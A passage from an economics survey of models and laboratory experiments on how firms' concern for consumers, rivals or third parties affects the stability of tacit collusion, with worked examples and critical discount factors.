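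### Which firm deviates first

At low weights the private firm has the higher threshold. Its quota is smaller than the public firm's, so when it produces more than agreed, its partner bears most of the loss from the lower price. But the difference is slight (0.521 against 0.516 at $\mu = 0.10$, and 0.550 against 0.530 at $\mu = 0.33$), and a small change in the model could reverse the order.

The public firm becomes more likely to deviate than the private firm somewhere between $\mu = 0.40$ and $\mu = 0.43$, and the gap between the two firms' thresholds widens from there. At $\mu = 0.60$ the public firm's threshold is 0.733, while the private firm's has fallen to 0.504. By then the private firm would lose a lot if collusion ended, because competing against a rival that produces so much would leave it with little profit.

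Another chapter of Mota's thesis suggests that much of this pattern depends on costs that rise with output. There the two firms are retailers that buy an input from a single supplier and pay the same price for every unit, so moving output between them saves nothing. The cartel always harms consumers in this model. The private retailer is more tempted to deviate if the supplier's cost per unit is constant or rises with output, while the public retailer is more tempted if that cost falls.

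An agreement can still shift output from the public firm to the private firm when unit costs are constant, if the public firm has a broader objective. Haraguchi and Matsumura (2017), in *Government-Leading Welfare-Improving Collusion*, consider a public firm that maximises total welfare, including its rival's profit. Unit costs are constant, the products are imperfect substitutes, and the government proposes the quotas. In any agreement that changes output, the public firm produces less than under competition and the private firm produces more. The public firm is then tempted to produce more than its quota, and the private firm less.

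Haraguchi and Matsumura also compare firms that set quantities with firms that set prices. Firms gain more by deviating when they set quantities, because the partner's output stays fixed for the period. When firms set prices, a private firm that raises its price loses customers to the public firm. But both sides also lose more from a return to competition when they set quantities. Very impatient firms therefore produce higher welfare by setting prices, and very patient firms by setting quantities.

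### The same two firms with equal quotas

*Coordinated effects of corporate social responsibility*, by Cunha and Mota, appears to reach the opposite conclusion about who deviates first. In its asymmetric case, one firm has a positive $\theta$ and the other cares only about profit. When the products are close substitutes and the socially concerned firm's concern is low, that firm is more tempted to deviate than its rival.

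For identical products, demand and costs are the same as in the public-private model, but the agreement is different. Cunha and Mota assume that the firms maximise the sum of their payoffs. Since the firms have the same costs, and marginal costs rise with output, the sum is highest when they split production evenly. Each firm therefore gets a quota of $1/(5-2\theta)$, however different their objectives are.

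An even split requires a larger output cut from the concerned firm, because it would produce more under competition. At $\theta = 0.1$, the concerned firm has to cut its output by 23 per cent and the profit maximiser by 14 per cent. The paper's formulas give critical discount factors of 0.945 for the concerned firm and 0.300 for the profit maximiser. Above about $\theta = 0.11$, the concerned firm prefers competition to the agreement for the rest of the range the model allows, so the agreement fails however patient the firms are.

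Bargaining over quotas makes the threshold much lower for the same pair. At $\theta = 0.11$, the concerned firm gets a quota of 0.224 and the other firm 0.195, for almost the same total as under equal quotas. The threshold is 0.521, and the profit maximiser is now slightly more likely to deviate than the concerned firm. So at low levels of concern, which firm breaks the agreement first depends largely on how they divide the output. This is a problem for rivals that collude without communicating, because they can't negotiate shares and may find an even split easiest to settle on.

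With complements, Cunha and Mota find that the profit maximiser is more tempted to deviate, except at the extreme end of their scale. As in the symmetric case, an agreement between makers of complements raises output. With moderate complementarity ($\gamma = -0.5$) and $\theta = 0.2$, the agreement raises each firm's output from about 0.4 to 0.53, and the thresholds are 0.723 for the profit maximiser and 0.381 for the concerned firm. Both would gain by cutting output, but the concerned firm also gives weight to the harm to consumers.

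Stronger complementarity makes the agreement easier to keep, as *Coordinated effects of corporate social responsibility* also reports. At $\gamma = -0.8$, the profit maximiser's threshold falls to 0.589. If the products are unrelated, no agreement is possible, because the concerned firm would like its partner to produce more but cannot make that profitable for the partner by changing its own output.

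### Do similar firms collude more easily?

Davies and Olczak write in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* that collusion is conventionally thought to be more likely among more symmetric firms, and that the empirical literature offers few stylised facts. Mota and colleagues say their result supports the conventional view, because the threshold in their model is lowest when both firms care only about profit.

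However, that comparison both makes the firms less alike and adds concern for consumers, which raises the threshold even when the firms share it equally. A fairer test holds the sum of the two consumer weights constant and varies only how it is split between the firms. The table applies this test to identical products, using the formulas and results of both models.

| Sum of the two consumer weights | Shared equally | All in one firm, bargained quotas | All in one firm, equal quotas |
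|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.518 | 0.521 | impossible |
| 0.50 | 0.527 | 0.550 | impossible |
| 0.67 | 0.532 | 0.762 | impossible |
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Similar firms have the lower threshold in every row, but when the firms can bargain over quotas, the advantage is negligible at low levels of concern. With bargained quotas, the threshold peaks near $\mu = 0.40$ and falls to 0.652 at $\mu = 0.43$, so collusion does not get steadily harder as the firms grow less alike.

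The last row shows a deeper problem with the claim. Two firms that each have a consumer weight of 0.5 already produce 1/3 each when they compete, so they gain nothing from an agreement and their lower threshold of 0.545 is of no use to them. The unequal pair needs an agreement to reach the same outcome, and both firms gain from it. Here, cooperation is worthwhile because the firms' objectives differ.

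*Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) points to a further exception, among price-setting firms with different costs. Under the grim trigger, a low-cost firm is hard to punish because it still earns a profit when competition returns. But its rivals can threaten to charge a price equal to the low-cost firm's own cost, which would leave it with no profit. With that threat, some collusion is possible at unequal costs whenever it would be possible at equal ones, although the most profitable agreements remain harder to sustain.

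The threat is somewhat artificial because the rival sets a price below its own cost and counts on never having to sell at that price. Miklós-Thal acknowledges this for the two-firm case. Like other harsh punishments, the threat would also work less well against a firm that cares about consumers.

Side payments are the more promising exception. Miklós-Thal finds that if firms can pay each other, unequal costs generally make collusion easier, because the efficient firm can produce most of the output and pay the others to stay idle. Firms with unequal objectives can make a similar trade. In the earlier example of unrelated products, with $\theta = 0.2$, a profit maximiser that raises its output from 0.333 to 0.357 loses about 0.0009 in profit, while the concerned firm values the consumers' gain at about 0.0016. Both firms are better off if the concerned firm pays the profit maximiser any amount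 between those two, even though quotas alone could achieve nothing in this case.

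## Models in which firms care about harm to others or about their rival

Every model so far has treated concern for the public as concern for customers. But a firm's output also affects its rival and people who never buy from it, such as those who live downwind of its factory. Concern for any of these groups can look like social responsibility, but each concern changes an agreement between rivals differently. A firm that cares about its customers wants the market to produce more, while one that cares about the people downwind wants it to produce less. A firm that cares about its rival is reluctant to cheat on the agreement, but also reluctant to retaliate if the rival cheats.

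### Three effects of altruism

*Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* (Povey, 2020) explains the mechanism with a parable. People on a desert island sit in their gardens drinking beer. One at a time, they each finish a bottle and either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. A thrown bottle does the neighbour 1 unit of harm. Avoiding the walk is worth $b$ to the drinker, where $b$ lies between 0 and 1 and varies with the distance to the bin. The harm exceeds this benefit, so the island as a whole is better off if everyone walks.

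Suppose each islander gives other people's welfare a weight of $w$ relative to their own. If nobody fears punishment, a drinker throws the bottle whenever $b > w$, so more altruism always means less litter. But the islanders can also threaten to aim all later bottles at anyone who litters, and altruism affects that threat in three ways.

Altruism reduces the gain from littering (the temptation effect). The most tempted drinker, who has the longest walk, gains $1-w$ by throwing. Altruism also makes punishment less painful (the severity effect), because a punished altruist takes some comfort in the walks the throwers have saved themselves. If all distances are equally likely, each bottle hurts by $1-w/2$ on average instead of 1. Finally, altruists dislike throwing bottles at people, even people who deserve it (the willingness effect). When the bin is close, they'll do it only if refusing would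 make them the next target.

While $w$ is no higher than the discount factor $\delta$, that fear is enough to make the punishers throw every bottle. The island then stays clean if

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\left(1-\frac{w}{2}\right) \;\geq\; 1-w.$$

At higher values of $w$ the punishers spare the offender some bottles, and the condition becomes stricter. Povey's formulas give these critical discount factors when all distances are equally likely:

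| Weight on others, $w$ | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.79 |

Moderate altruism helps because it reduces the temptation to litter more than it weakens the punishment. Above 0.42, the willingness effect dominates. At $w = 0.8$ and the critical discount factor, punishers throw a bottle only when avoiding the walk is worth more than 0.68 to them, so an offender is spared about two-thirds of the bottles. Povey shows that, however the distances vary, the level of altruism that keeps the island clean over the widest range of discount factors lies between about 38 and 100 per cent.

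This standard is strict because a single thrown bottle counts as failure. Islanders with a $w$ of 0.9 who face no threat litter only when the burden of the walk is nearly as great as the harm. Their littering wastes 0.005 per turn on average, compared with 0.5 among selfish islanders who face no threat. Here strong altruism weakens the threat but also removes most of the need for it, although Povey argues that the loss from too much altruism is often more than negligible.

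Bernheim and Stark first stated the basic idea in 1988, in work on altruism within families: if altruism improves how people treat each other without an agreement, they have less to fear from losing the agreement. They added that others may take altruists for "softies" and ignore their threats.

### When altruism helps a repeated agreement

The islanders each move only once, whereas firms meet again and again. Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, puts altruism into a repeated game much closer to the cartel model. In each period, two players choose how large a gift to give each other. A gift of size $a$ is worth $a$ to the recipient and costs the giver $c(a)$. Player $i$'s payoff is a weighted average of the two players' material gains:

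$$(1-\alpha)\,[a_j - c(a_i)] + \alpha\,[a_i - c(a_j)].$$

Altruism, $\alpha$, runs from 0 (selfish) to 1/2, where a player values the other's gain as much as its own and the two have no conflict of interest. Selfish players give only if they have an agreement, but altruists give even without one, up to the point where the marginal cost of the gift equals $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

Write $G$ for the payoff under an agreement to give more than that, $T$ for the payoff from cheating once, and $P$ for the payoff after cooperation has broken down. The critical discount factor is $(T-G)/(T-P)$, the same formula as for a cartel. Altruism lowers $T$, because the cheat minds the partner's loss. It also raises $P$, because both players go on giving after the breakdown. Cooperation becomes harder if

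$$\frac{dP/d\alpha}{G-P} \;>\; \frac{-\,dT/d\alpha}{T-G}.$$

In words, altruism hurts when it shrinks the penalty for cheating by a larger percentage than it shrinks the reward.

Which of these happens depends on the cost of giving. Nakao compares $c(a) = a^2$ with $c(a) = a^4$. For each cost function, the table shows the results of an agreement to give the gift that is best for the pair, and the share of that gift each player would give without an agreement.

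| Altruism, $\alpha$ | Unprompted gift, cost $a^2$ | Critical discount factor, cost $a^2$ | Unprompted gift, cost $a^4$ | Critical discount factor, cost $a^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.49 | 37% | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 11% | 0.47 | 48% | 0.36 |
| 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | 43% | 0.41 | 75% | 0.37 |
| 0.40 | 67% | 0.38 | 87% | 0.35 |

With a cost of $a^2$, altruism always makes cooperation easier. With $a^4$, small gifts cost almost nothing, so even a slightly altruistic player gives a good deal without an agreement. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the players already get about half the benefit of full cooperation this way, which makes ending the agreement a much weaker punishment. Cooperation is hardest at an $\alpha$ of about 0.2. Above that, the players' interests converge, and the temptation to break the agreement shrinks faster than the penalty for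 doing so.

The critical discount factor falls only to 0.33 as $\alpha$ approaches 1/2, though, and never returns to 0.25. Selfish players therefore have the lowest threshold for this agreement until altruism is perfect and no agreement is needed. If the players agree to give only two-thirds of the best gift, the threshold rises from 0.07 to about 0.10 but then falls to zero at an $\alpha$ of 0.23, where each would give that much anyway.

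In Povey's terms, the damage in this game comes entirely from the willingness effect. The penalty shrinks because players who care about each other won't stop giving. A breakdown hurts both players equally, so neither gains anything that would console the other.

Nakao cites two findings that seem to fit from group lending, where borrowers have to press each other to repay. Ahlin and Townsend found in 2007 that altruism among borrowers in Thailand was associated with worse repayment. Guinnane argued in 1994 that a German system of rural credit failed in Ireland in the late nineteenth century because borrowers there were too close to each other to threaten defaulters. Neither study separates altruism from other features of a close community, such as shared bad harvests, so they are suggestive at best.

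### Shares in a rival

A firm that holds shares in its rival receives part of the rival's profit, so it has a reason to care about that profit whatever its managers feel. Such holdings are also easier to observe than altruism between companies. *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion* (Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel, 2006) lists several of them. Microsoft bought about 7 per cent of Apple's non-voting stock in 1997, and Gillette acquired 22.9 per cent of the non-voting stock of Wilkinson Sword, one of its largest rivals in razors. The holdings are passive, meaning they give a share of profit without a say in decisions.

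Malueg showed in 1992 that such stakes can make collusion between quantity-setting firms easier or harder, for the same reason that altruism can in Nakao's game. De Haas and Paha (2020) explain in *Non-Controlling Minority Shareholdings and Collusion* that a firm that deviates loses some of the dividend from the rival it has cheated. But the stakes also soften ordinary competition, so a return to competition is a milder punishment.

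De Haas and Paha write the payoff of firm $i$'s majority owner as $(1-s_j)\pi_i + s_i\pi_j$, where $s_i$ is the owner's stake in the rival and $s_j$ is the rival owner's stake in firm $i$. If each stake is 25 per cent, an owner values the rival's profit at a third of the profit of its own firm. This is a large concern by the standards of the models above, but it has quite different effects in different markets:

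| Form of competition | Critical discount factor, no stakes | Critical discount factor, 25 per cent stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, identical products | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Prices, differentiated products | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Quantities, identical products | 0.53 | 0.51 |

(The middle row assumes linear demand, with a firm's sales responding half as strongly to its rival's price as to its own.)

When firms with identical products compete on price, competition leaves both with no profit whatever stakes they hold in each other, so the stakes change only the gain from deviating. When firms set quantities, 25 per cent stakes reduce the gain from deviating by 67 per cent and the loss in every later period by 64 per cent, so the two effects nearly cancel. With these stakes, the agreement also raises each firm's payoff by only about 4 per cent over competition, compared with 12.5 per cent when the firms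 hold no shares in each other.

Gilo and colleagues study the identical-product case with any number of firms and prove that a larger stake in a rival never makes collusion harder, though it does not always make it easier. Whether the agreement survives depends on the firm with the strongest reason to deviate, which competition lawyers call a maverick, so a larger stake helps only if it affects the maverick's incentives. To guarantee that effect, every firm must hold shares in at least one rival, a maverick must have a direct or indirect stake in the firm that increases its holding, and the firm whose shares are bought must not be a maverick.

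They also argue that the stabilising effect probably dominates in practice, because firms would otherwise have no reason to buy into their rivals. This argument is weak because stakes that soften ordinary competition are profitable even if no one colludes. Malueg had shown that stakes can destabilise an agreement under some convex demand curves, along which the price falls steeply at first and then flattens out. De Haas and Paha find more ways this can happen. They show that a firm may become more likely to deviate when its rival buys shares in it, because the rival will then compete less fiercely after the agreement breaks down. Fines make stakes more likely to destabilise an agreement, since a fined rival pays a smaller dividend whether or not the agreement holds.

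Rivals seldom hold equal stakes in each other. In 2018 Renault owned 43 per cent of Nissan, which owned 15 per cent of Renault. Pal and Petrakis, in *Asymmetric Passive Cross Ownership and Tacit Collusion*, analyse unequal stakes in the linear quantity-setting model and let the firms bargain over how to split the collusive profit. If the firms have equal bargaining power, making the stakes more unequal makes collusion less stable. If bargaining power follows from the stakes themselves, so that the firm with the larger holding gets the better deal, only the sum of the two stakes, $S$, matters:

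$$\delta^* = \frac{(3-S)^2}{17-10S+S^2}.$$

Pal and Petrakis stress that larger stakes can sometimes undermine collusion, but the effect is tiny in their example. One firm owns 10 per cent of its rival and has 40 per cent of the bargaining power, while the rival owns 42 per cent of the first firm. The critical discount factor is 0.5134. Adding one percentage point to both stakes raises it to 0.5135, and widening the gap between them by two points raises it to 0.517. As in bargaining between public and private firms, the division of the gains can decide which partner breaks the agreement first. A partner with too much bargaining power may profit by giving some of it up if the other would otherwise break the agreement.

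### Concern that depends on the rival's behaviour

The weakness of both altruism and shareholdings is that a firm still cares about its rival after the rival has cheated. Reciprocity avoids this problem because a reciprocal firm wishes its rival well when the rival behaves kindly and ill when it doesn't.

İriş and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *Tacit Collusion under Fairness and Reciprocity*, give each firm a payoff equal to its own profit plus a weight times each rival's profit. The weight rises with the price the firm expects that rival to charge. They prove that reciprocity lowers the critical discount factor if firms see the collusive price as kind, which makes the weight positive, and see the punishment price as unkind or neutral. A firm then gains less by undercutting a rival it likes. After collusion breaks down, firms that resent each other charge less than selfish firms would, which makes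 the punishment harsher.

Firms set prices in their model, but the linear quantity-setting example shows roughly how large the effect is. If firms always put a weight of 0.2 on the rival's profit, the critical discount factor is 0.516, only slightly below the 0.529 for selfish firms. If the weight is 0.2 while the agreement lasts and −0.2 after it breaks down, it is 0.128.

The improvement depends partly on what counts as a penalty. About two-thirds of the penalty in this example comes from a change in feelings, as a firm stops enjoying its rival's profit and begins to resent it. Managers may not weigh a future grudge this way when they decide whether to cheat. But if the penalty included only the lost profit, the critical discount factor would still be 0.30, so the direction of the result does not depend on counting the change in feelings.

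What the firms regard as kind matters more. İriş and Santos-Pinto assume that a high price looks kind to a rival, which is natural when both firms want profit. A firm that cares about customers might see it as unkind, and the proof would no longer apply. When rivals cannot observe each other well, a resentful firm that mistakes bad luck for cheating will also start a harsher price war than a selfish firm would.

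### Harm to people outside the market

Pollution is the standard example of harm to third parties. Lambertini and Tampieri find that concern for environmental damage, unlike concern for consumer surplus, helps firms hold back together under partial collusion. They find that it has no effect under full collusion.

Concern about harm favours lower output, yet it helps a weak agreement but not a strong one. The linear example gives the same two results and shows why. Suppose that each firm's payoff is its profit minus $h$ times the total output of both firms, where $h$ is the harm weight (how much a firm counts damage its industry does to third parties) multiplied by the damage per unit. At $h = 0.1$, a firm counts the harm from each unit as a tenth of the gap between the most any buyer would pay for a unit and the unit cost.

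A firm acting alone produces $(1-h)/3$. Under the agreement that suits them best, each produces $(1-2h)/4$. The harm from an extra unit counts twice here because both firms mind it, so the firms agree to a deeper cut as $h$ rises. The gain from deviating and the loss in every later period are

$$\pi^D - \pi^A = \frac{(1+2h)^2}{64}, \qquad \pi^A - \pi^N = \frac{(1+2h)^2}{72}.$$

Both grow in the same proportion, so the critical discount factor stays at 9/17. Concern for third parties makes the full agreement more valuable (by 44 per cent at $h = 0.1$) but no easier to keep. Concern for consumers, by contrast, reduced that value to zero.

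Under partial collusion, the deepest cut in output that each firm can sustain is

$$\frac{4\delta(1+2h)}{3(9-\delta)},$$

which rises with $h$. With a discount factor of 0.3, firms that ignore the harm can cut output by 14 per cent from the competitive level, and firms with $h = 0.1$ can cut it by 18 per cent. The full agreement doesn't benefit in this way because its target moves: the cut that firms want grows as fast as the cut that they can sustain.

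Concern for harm makes a large difference when the target is fixed. The table adds this concern to the earlier calculation for consumers, in which each firm has to keep to an output of 1/4.

| Consumer weight, $\theta$ | No concern for harm | $h = 0.1$ | $h = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | impossible | 0.74 | 0.39 |

A firm with $\theta = 0.2$ and $h = 0.1$ is about as reliable a partner as one that cares only about profit. This matters for any product with both large benefits and large dangers, because a developer that takes both seriously has both $\theta$ and $h$ above zero. In the linear model, firms have a reason to restrain each other as long as $1 - 2\theta + 2h$ is positive. At $\theta = 0.5$, that reason would disappear if firms had no concern for harm, but any $h$ above zero preserves it.

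These results depend on firms caring about the harm their rivals do. Concern supports an agreement less well when each firm cares only about the harm it does itself. Such a firm behaves as if its unit cost had risen by $h$. It produces less, but it has no new reason to want its rival to produce less, and impatient firms of this kind can sustain only the same 14 per cent cut as before. The fixed target still becomes easier to sustain, because the firms start closer to it, but the effect is smaller. At $h = 0.1$ the critical discount factor is 0.36, compared with 0.27 when firms also care about the harm their rivals do.

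Concern for harm makes firms more reluctant to punish a deviation, because they punish by producing more, which adds to the damage they all want to avoid. At $h = 0.1$ each firm produces 0.30 after a breakdown instead of 0.33, and a threat to flood the market is less believable. But the extra output also hurts the deviator more, and concern for pollution, unlike concern for consumers, does not limit how far the deviator's payoff can fall. In the linear model, the greater harm to the deviator and the weaker temptation to deviate outweigh the punishers' reluctance.

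The table below compares the three concerns for agreements to limit output. In the three middle columns, the agreed output is fixed. The last column also covers agreements that the firms adjust to suit themselves.

| Firms care about | Gain from deviating (temptation) | Pain of a given punishment (severity) | Readiness to punish (willingness) | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Larger | Smaller | Greater | Rises slightly if the terms adjust, steeply if they are fixed |
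| Third parties whom the product harms | Smaller | Larger | Less | Unchanged if the terms adjust, falls if they are fixed |
| The rival | Smaller | Smaller if the punisher gains by punishing, otherwise unchanged | Less, unless the concern turns to resentment | Usually falls, but can rise if competition becomes much milder |

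## Laboratory experiments on collusion and harm to outsiders

The models in the last three sections assume that each firm puts a fixed weight on other people's welfare, and predict how it would behave. In a laboratory, researchers can test whether people have such weights and act on them when money is at stake. They can test whether people collude less when it harms outsiders, and whether generous people cooperate more when they meet repeatedly. The evidence on the first question is mixed, and the answer to the second is mostly no.

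### Restraint as a gift to a rival

In a public goods game, each member of a group can pay something to benefit the whole group. *Competition as a Socially Desirable Dilemma* (Engel 2006) points out that cartel discipline has the same structure for the firms involved. In the two-firm example from the first section, a firm that keeps to its quota instead of deviating gives up 2/128 in profit and raises its rival's profit by 4/128. The firms together gain 2/128, but buyers lose 9/128, so keeping to the quota does more harm than good overall.

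The parallel is useful because people in public goods experiments contribute more than selfish players would. Many are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to. *Competition as a socially desirable dilemma theory vs. experimental evidence* applies this idea to cartels by modeling oligopoly as a public good. Firms may accept some risk of being exploited in the hope that their restraint pays off, which would make collusion more common than a one-period model predicts. But they may be less willing to collude if the harm to buyers is obvious and they know that society disapproves.

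### Harm to outsiders in the prisoner's dilemma

Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, tested this second possibility with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation between the players could harm a passive outsider. The harm significantly reduced conditional cooperation. They ruled out reciprocity, a preference for efficiency and dislike of inequality, leaving guilt as the remaining explanation. The guilt was strongest when the players enriched themselves at the outsider's expense.

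This is evidence for the temptation effect, since a player who feels guilty about cooperating has more to gain by defecting. *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities* (2022) also tested games in which two players' cooperation could harm a third person. The harm reduced cooperation mainly among women prone to guilt. Without it, men and women cooperated equally. Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues (2018), in *Parochial cooperation in nested intergroup dilemmas is reduced when it harms out-groups*, found that people also cooperate less with their own group when doing so harms another group.

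In the closest test of tacit collusion, Johnsen and Kvaløy's *Conspiracy Against the Public* (2018), 120 Norwegian students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each student earned 40 units in a round if both colluded and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the partner earned 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, and students changed partners when a match ended. Half of the students played only for themselves. For the other half, every defection also sent 25 units to the student organisation that represents everyone at the university, so colluding deprived the organisation of money.

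The continuation probability plays the role of the discount factor here. For a student who cares only about money, the critical discount factor is 0.40, so collusion is easy to sustain at 0.75. Suppose instead that a student counts each unit the organisation receives as $w$ units of their own. The formula from the first section then gives

$$\delta^* = \frac{(50+25w)-40}{(50+25w)-(25+50w)} = \frac{2+5w}{5(1-w)}.$$

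This rises to 0.56 at $w = 0.1$ and 0.75 at $w = 0.2$. Above $w = 0.3$ collusion is impossible, because the student would prefer mutual defection. As with a fixed output target, the players cannot settle on a milder agreement, so even modest concern should make collusion much harder to sustain through the temptation and severity effects.

In the first round, students whose defections helped the organisation colluded less than the others, at 35 per cent compared with 55 per cent. But their collusion rate began to climb after about eight matches, and over the whole experiment they colluded in 48 per cent of rounds, compared with 37 per cent for the others. That difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level. After adjusting for the students' characteristics and the length of matches, Johnsen and Kvaløy estimate a difference of 14 percentage points, with stronger statistical support,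 and 21 points in the last 11 matches. Collusive partnerships also lasted longer among the students whose defections helped the organisation.

Fading concern for the organisation could explain why the two groups converged, but not why the second overtook the first. Johnsen and Kvaløy favour an explanation from Malmendier and Schmidt, in which people grow to care about someone who treats them better than they expected. A student who expects the partner to defect for the good of the organisation is pleasantly surprised when the partner colludes, and colludes in return. In the formula, a student with $w = 0.2$ would need to weight the partner's earnings about 0.3 times as much as their own to bring the critical discount factor back to 0.40. This explanation is close to the reciprocity that İriş and Santos-Pinto modelled, except that the students come to care about each other because their collusion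 harms outsiders.

The finding is somewhat uncertain because students changed partners within groups of 20, so a habit of colluding could spread through a whole session, and there were only three sessions of each kind. The statistical tests account for repeated choices by the same student but not for this spread. The reported earnings imply averages of roughly 33, 29 and 30 units a round in the three ordinary sessions, and 33, 30 and 35 in the three with the organisation. The early drop in collusion is more reliable, because students had not yet learned from one another, and it agrees with Engel and Zhurakhovska's result.

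### Sellers who may agree on a fair product

Most agreements between real firms are about something more specific than whether to cooperate. In *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?*, Gomez Martinez, Onderstal and Schinkel (2025) let sellers agree on how responsible their products would be. Competition law sometimes exempts such agreements from its ban on cartels. The three experiments took place in Amsterdam and had 368 participants in total.

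In the first, 136 students traded in small markets, each with two sellers, one buyer and a bystander. Each seller chose between a fair and an unfair good, saw the other's choice, and then set a price. Either good was worth 80 francs (8 euros) to the buyer. The fair good cost 15 francs to produce. The unfair good cost nothing to produce, but the bystander lost 70 francs if the buyer bought it. The students played 24 rounds with changing partners. Bystanders kept their role throughout, while the others switched between selling and buying.

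In half of the design, with 72 students, the sellers could first negotiate over which good each would offer. One proposed a combination of goods, and the other could accept it or make a counterproposal. An accepted proposal was binding, but the sellers still competed on price. The other 64 students could not negotiate.

The theory behind the experiment predicts that negotiation helps only when both sellers are selfish. Without negotiation, two selfish sellers would both offer the cheap, unfair good and compete away their profits. If they can negotiate, one of them switches to the fair good so that they no longer compete directly, and both charge more. Sellers who care about the bystander offer the fair good even without negotiating.

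Across all markets, negotiation made no significant difference to the share of fair goods sold, which was 65 per cent without it and 64 per cent with it ($p = 0.82$). But sellers who could negotiate were more likely to offer the same good as each other, whether fair or unfair. The second and third experiments, described below, gave similar results. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for sellers who could not negotiate and the second for those who could.

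| | Bystander in the room | Carbon offsets | Fair-only agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading rounds ending in a fair sale | 65%, 64% | 35%, 35% | 71%, 65% |
| Both sellers offer the fair good | 43%, 55% | 18%, 23% | 45%, 50% |
| Both offer the unfair good | 13%, 22% | 46%, 52% | 13%, 20% |
| One offers each | 43%, 23% | 36%, 25% | 42%, 30% |
| Average price of the fair good, francs | 25.0, 24.2 | 34.1, 27.5 | 29.3, 29.6 |

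The most troubling result is that the share of markets with only unfair goods rose from 13 to 22 per cent. Even among pairs in the more generous half of the students, it rose from 5 to 16 per cent. Gomez Martinez and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that sellers may have liked to conform, or that nobody wanted to be the fair seller in a mixed market because the unfair one could expect to earn more. They also see a hint of tacit collusion. Price competition should get tougher when more sellers offer identical goods, but average prices barely moved.

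In the first experiment, selfish pairs (those where both sellers had always put their own earnings first in an earlier test) behaved as predicted. The share of fair goods sold in their markets rose from 20 to 63 per cent when they could negotiate. But this result comes from 48 markets and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. When selfish pairs could negotiate, 80 per cent of their offers were mixed and 20 per cent were all unfair. These round figures suggest that there may have been as few as five markets where selfish pairs could negotiate. In the second experiment, negotiation didn't make selfish pairs more likely to offer different goods.

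Sellers' own concern for others was a much better guide to what they offered. The earlier test measured how much each student would give up to spare someone else a loss of 70 francs. Every extra 10 francs a seller was willing to give up multiplied the odds of offering the fair good by about 1.5 in the first experiment, 3 in the second and 2.4 in the third. Acting on this concern also cost sellers money. In the first experiment, buyers whose sellers did not negotiate paid only about 7 francs more for the fair good, so its seller absorbed 8 of the 15 francs it cost to make.

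In the third experiment, with 136 new students, sellers could agree only that both would offer the fair good, a restriction meant to prevent abuse. Each voted on the proposal, and a single vote against it left both free to choose. They reached an agreement in fewer than half of the cases, and the share of markets with only unfair goods still rose from 13 to 20 per cent, possibly because a seller who votes in favour and sees the proposal fail learns that the other is against it. A conditional cooperator might then give up on the fair good too.

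Because agreements were binding and partners changed every round, no seller could break an agreement about products or punish another for doing so. The experiment therefore gives only indirect evidence about the temptation effect, by showing that people will give up profit to spare an outsider. It doesn't test the severity or willingness effects. It also shows that the opportunity to coordinate doesn't replace concern for outsiders, and that people can use it to agree on the harmful option.

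### Do generous people cooperate more?

If altruism makes cheating less attractive, generous people should be more reliable partners in a repeated game. In *Who cooperates in repeated games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) compared 278 subjects' choices in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the amounts they gave away in a dictator game, where each subject divided $6 with a stranger who had no say. Most of the subjects were undergraduates in the Boston area.

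In the repeated game, cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment. Each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. One move in eight, chosen at random, turned into its opposite, and the partner could not tell an accident from a deliberate defection. Without such errors, the critical discount factor would be the cost divided by the benefit, which is at most 0.67. That is below 7/8, so cooperation would be an equilibrium in every treatment. With errors, cooperation is not an equilibrium when the benefit is 3 units, and a selfish player in that treatment should always defect.

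Giving in the dictator game predicted cooperation only in that treatment. In the other three, generous subjects were no more likely than selfish ones to cooperate in the first round or overall. If anything, selfish subjects were slightly less likely to defect all the time. In a questionnaire, most subjects rated their own long-term earnings as a more important reason to cooperate than helping the partner or doing the right thing.

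This doesn't refute the models of altruism, which mostly predict a shift in the critical discount factor. When players are already patient enough to cooperate out of self-interest, a small shift in either direction makes no difference. Altruism should matter when players' patience is near or below the threshold, and it was below the threshold in the one treatment where giving predicted cooperation. In that treatment, a player who valued a unit for their partner at more than two-thirds of a unit for themselves would help without any prospect of reward.

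Dreber and colleagues also studied how subjects responded to defection, which bears on the willingness effect. Generous subjects were no more likely than less generous ones to wait for several defections before retaliating. They were more likely to return to cooperation after retaliating, but only in the treatment where cooperation was not an equilibrium. Povey's model suggests that altruists would punish less harshly, but retaliation in this game means not paying to help someone, and few people may feel they owe help to a partner who has stopped helping them.

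### Altruists spend less on punishment

The willingness effect is easier to see when punishing costs the punisher money. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, cite a public goods experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which American students could pay to reduce the earnings of members who contributed little. Students whose altruism was one standard deviation higher spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. Hwang and Bowles also cite a study of Russian adults by Gächter and Herrmann, in which people who contributed more to the group punished low contributors less, after adjusting for the size of the shortfall and many personal characteristics.

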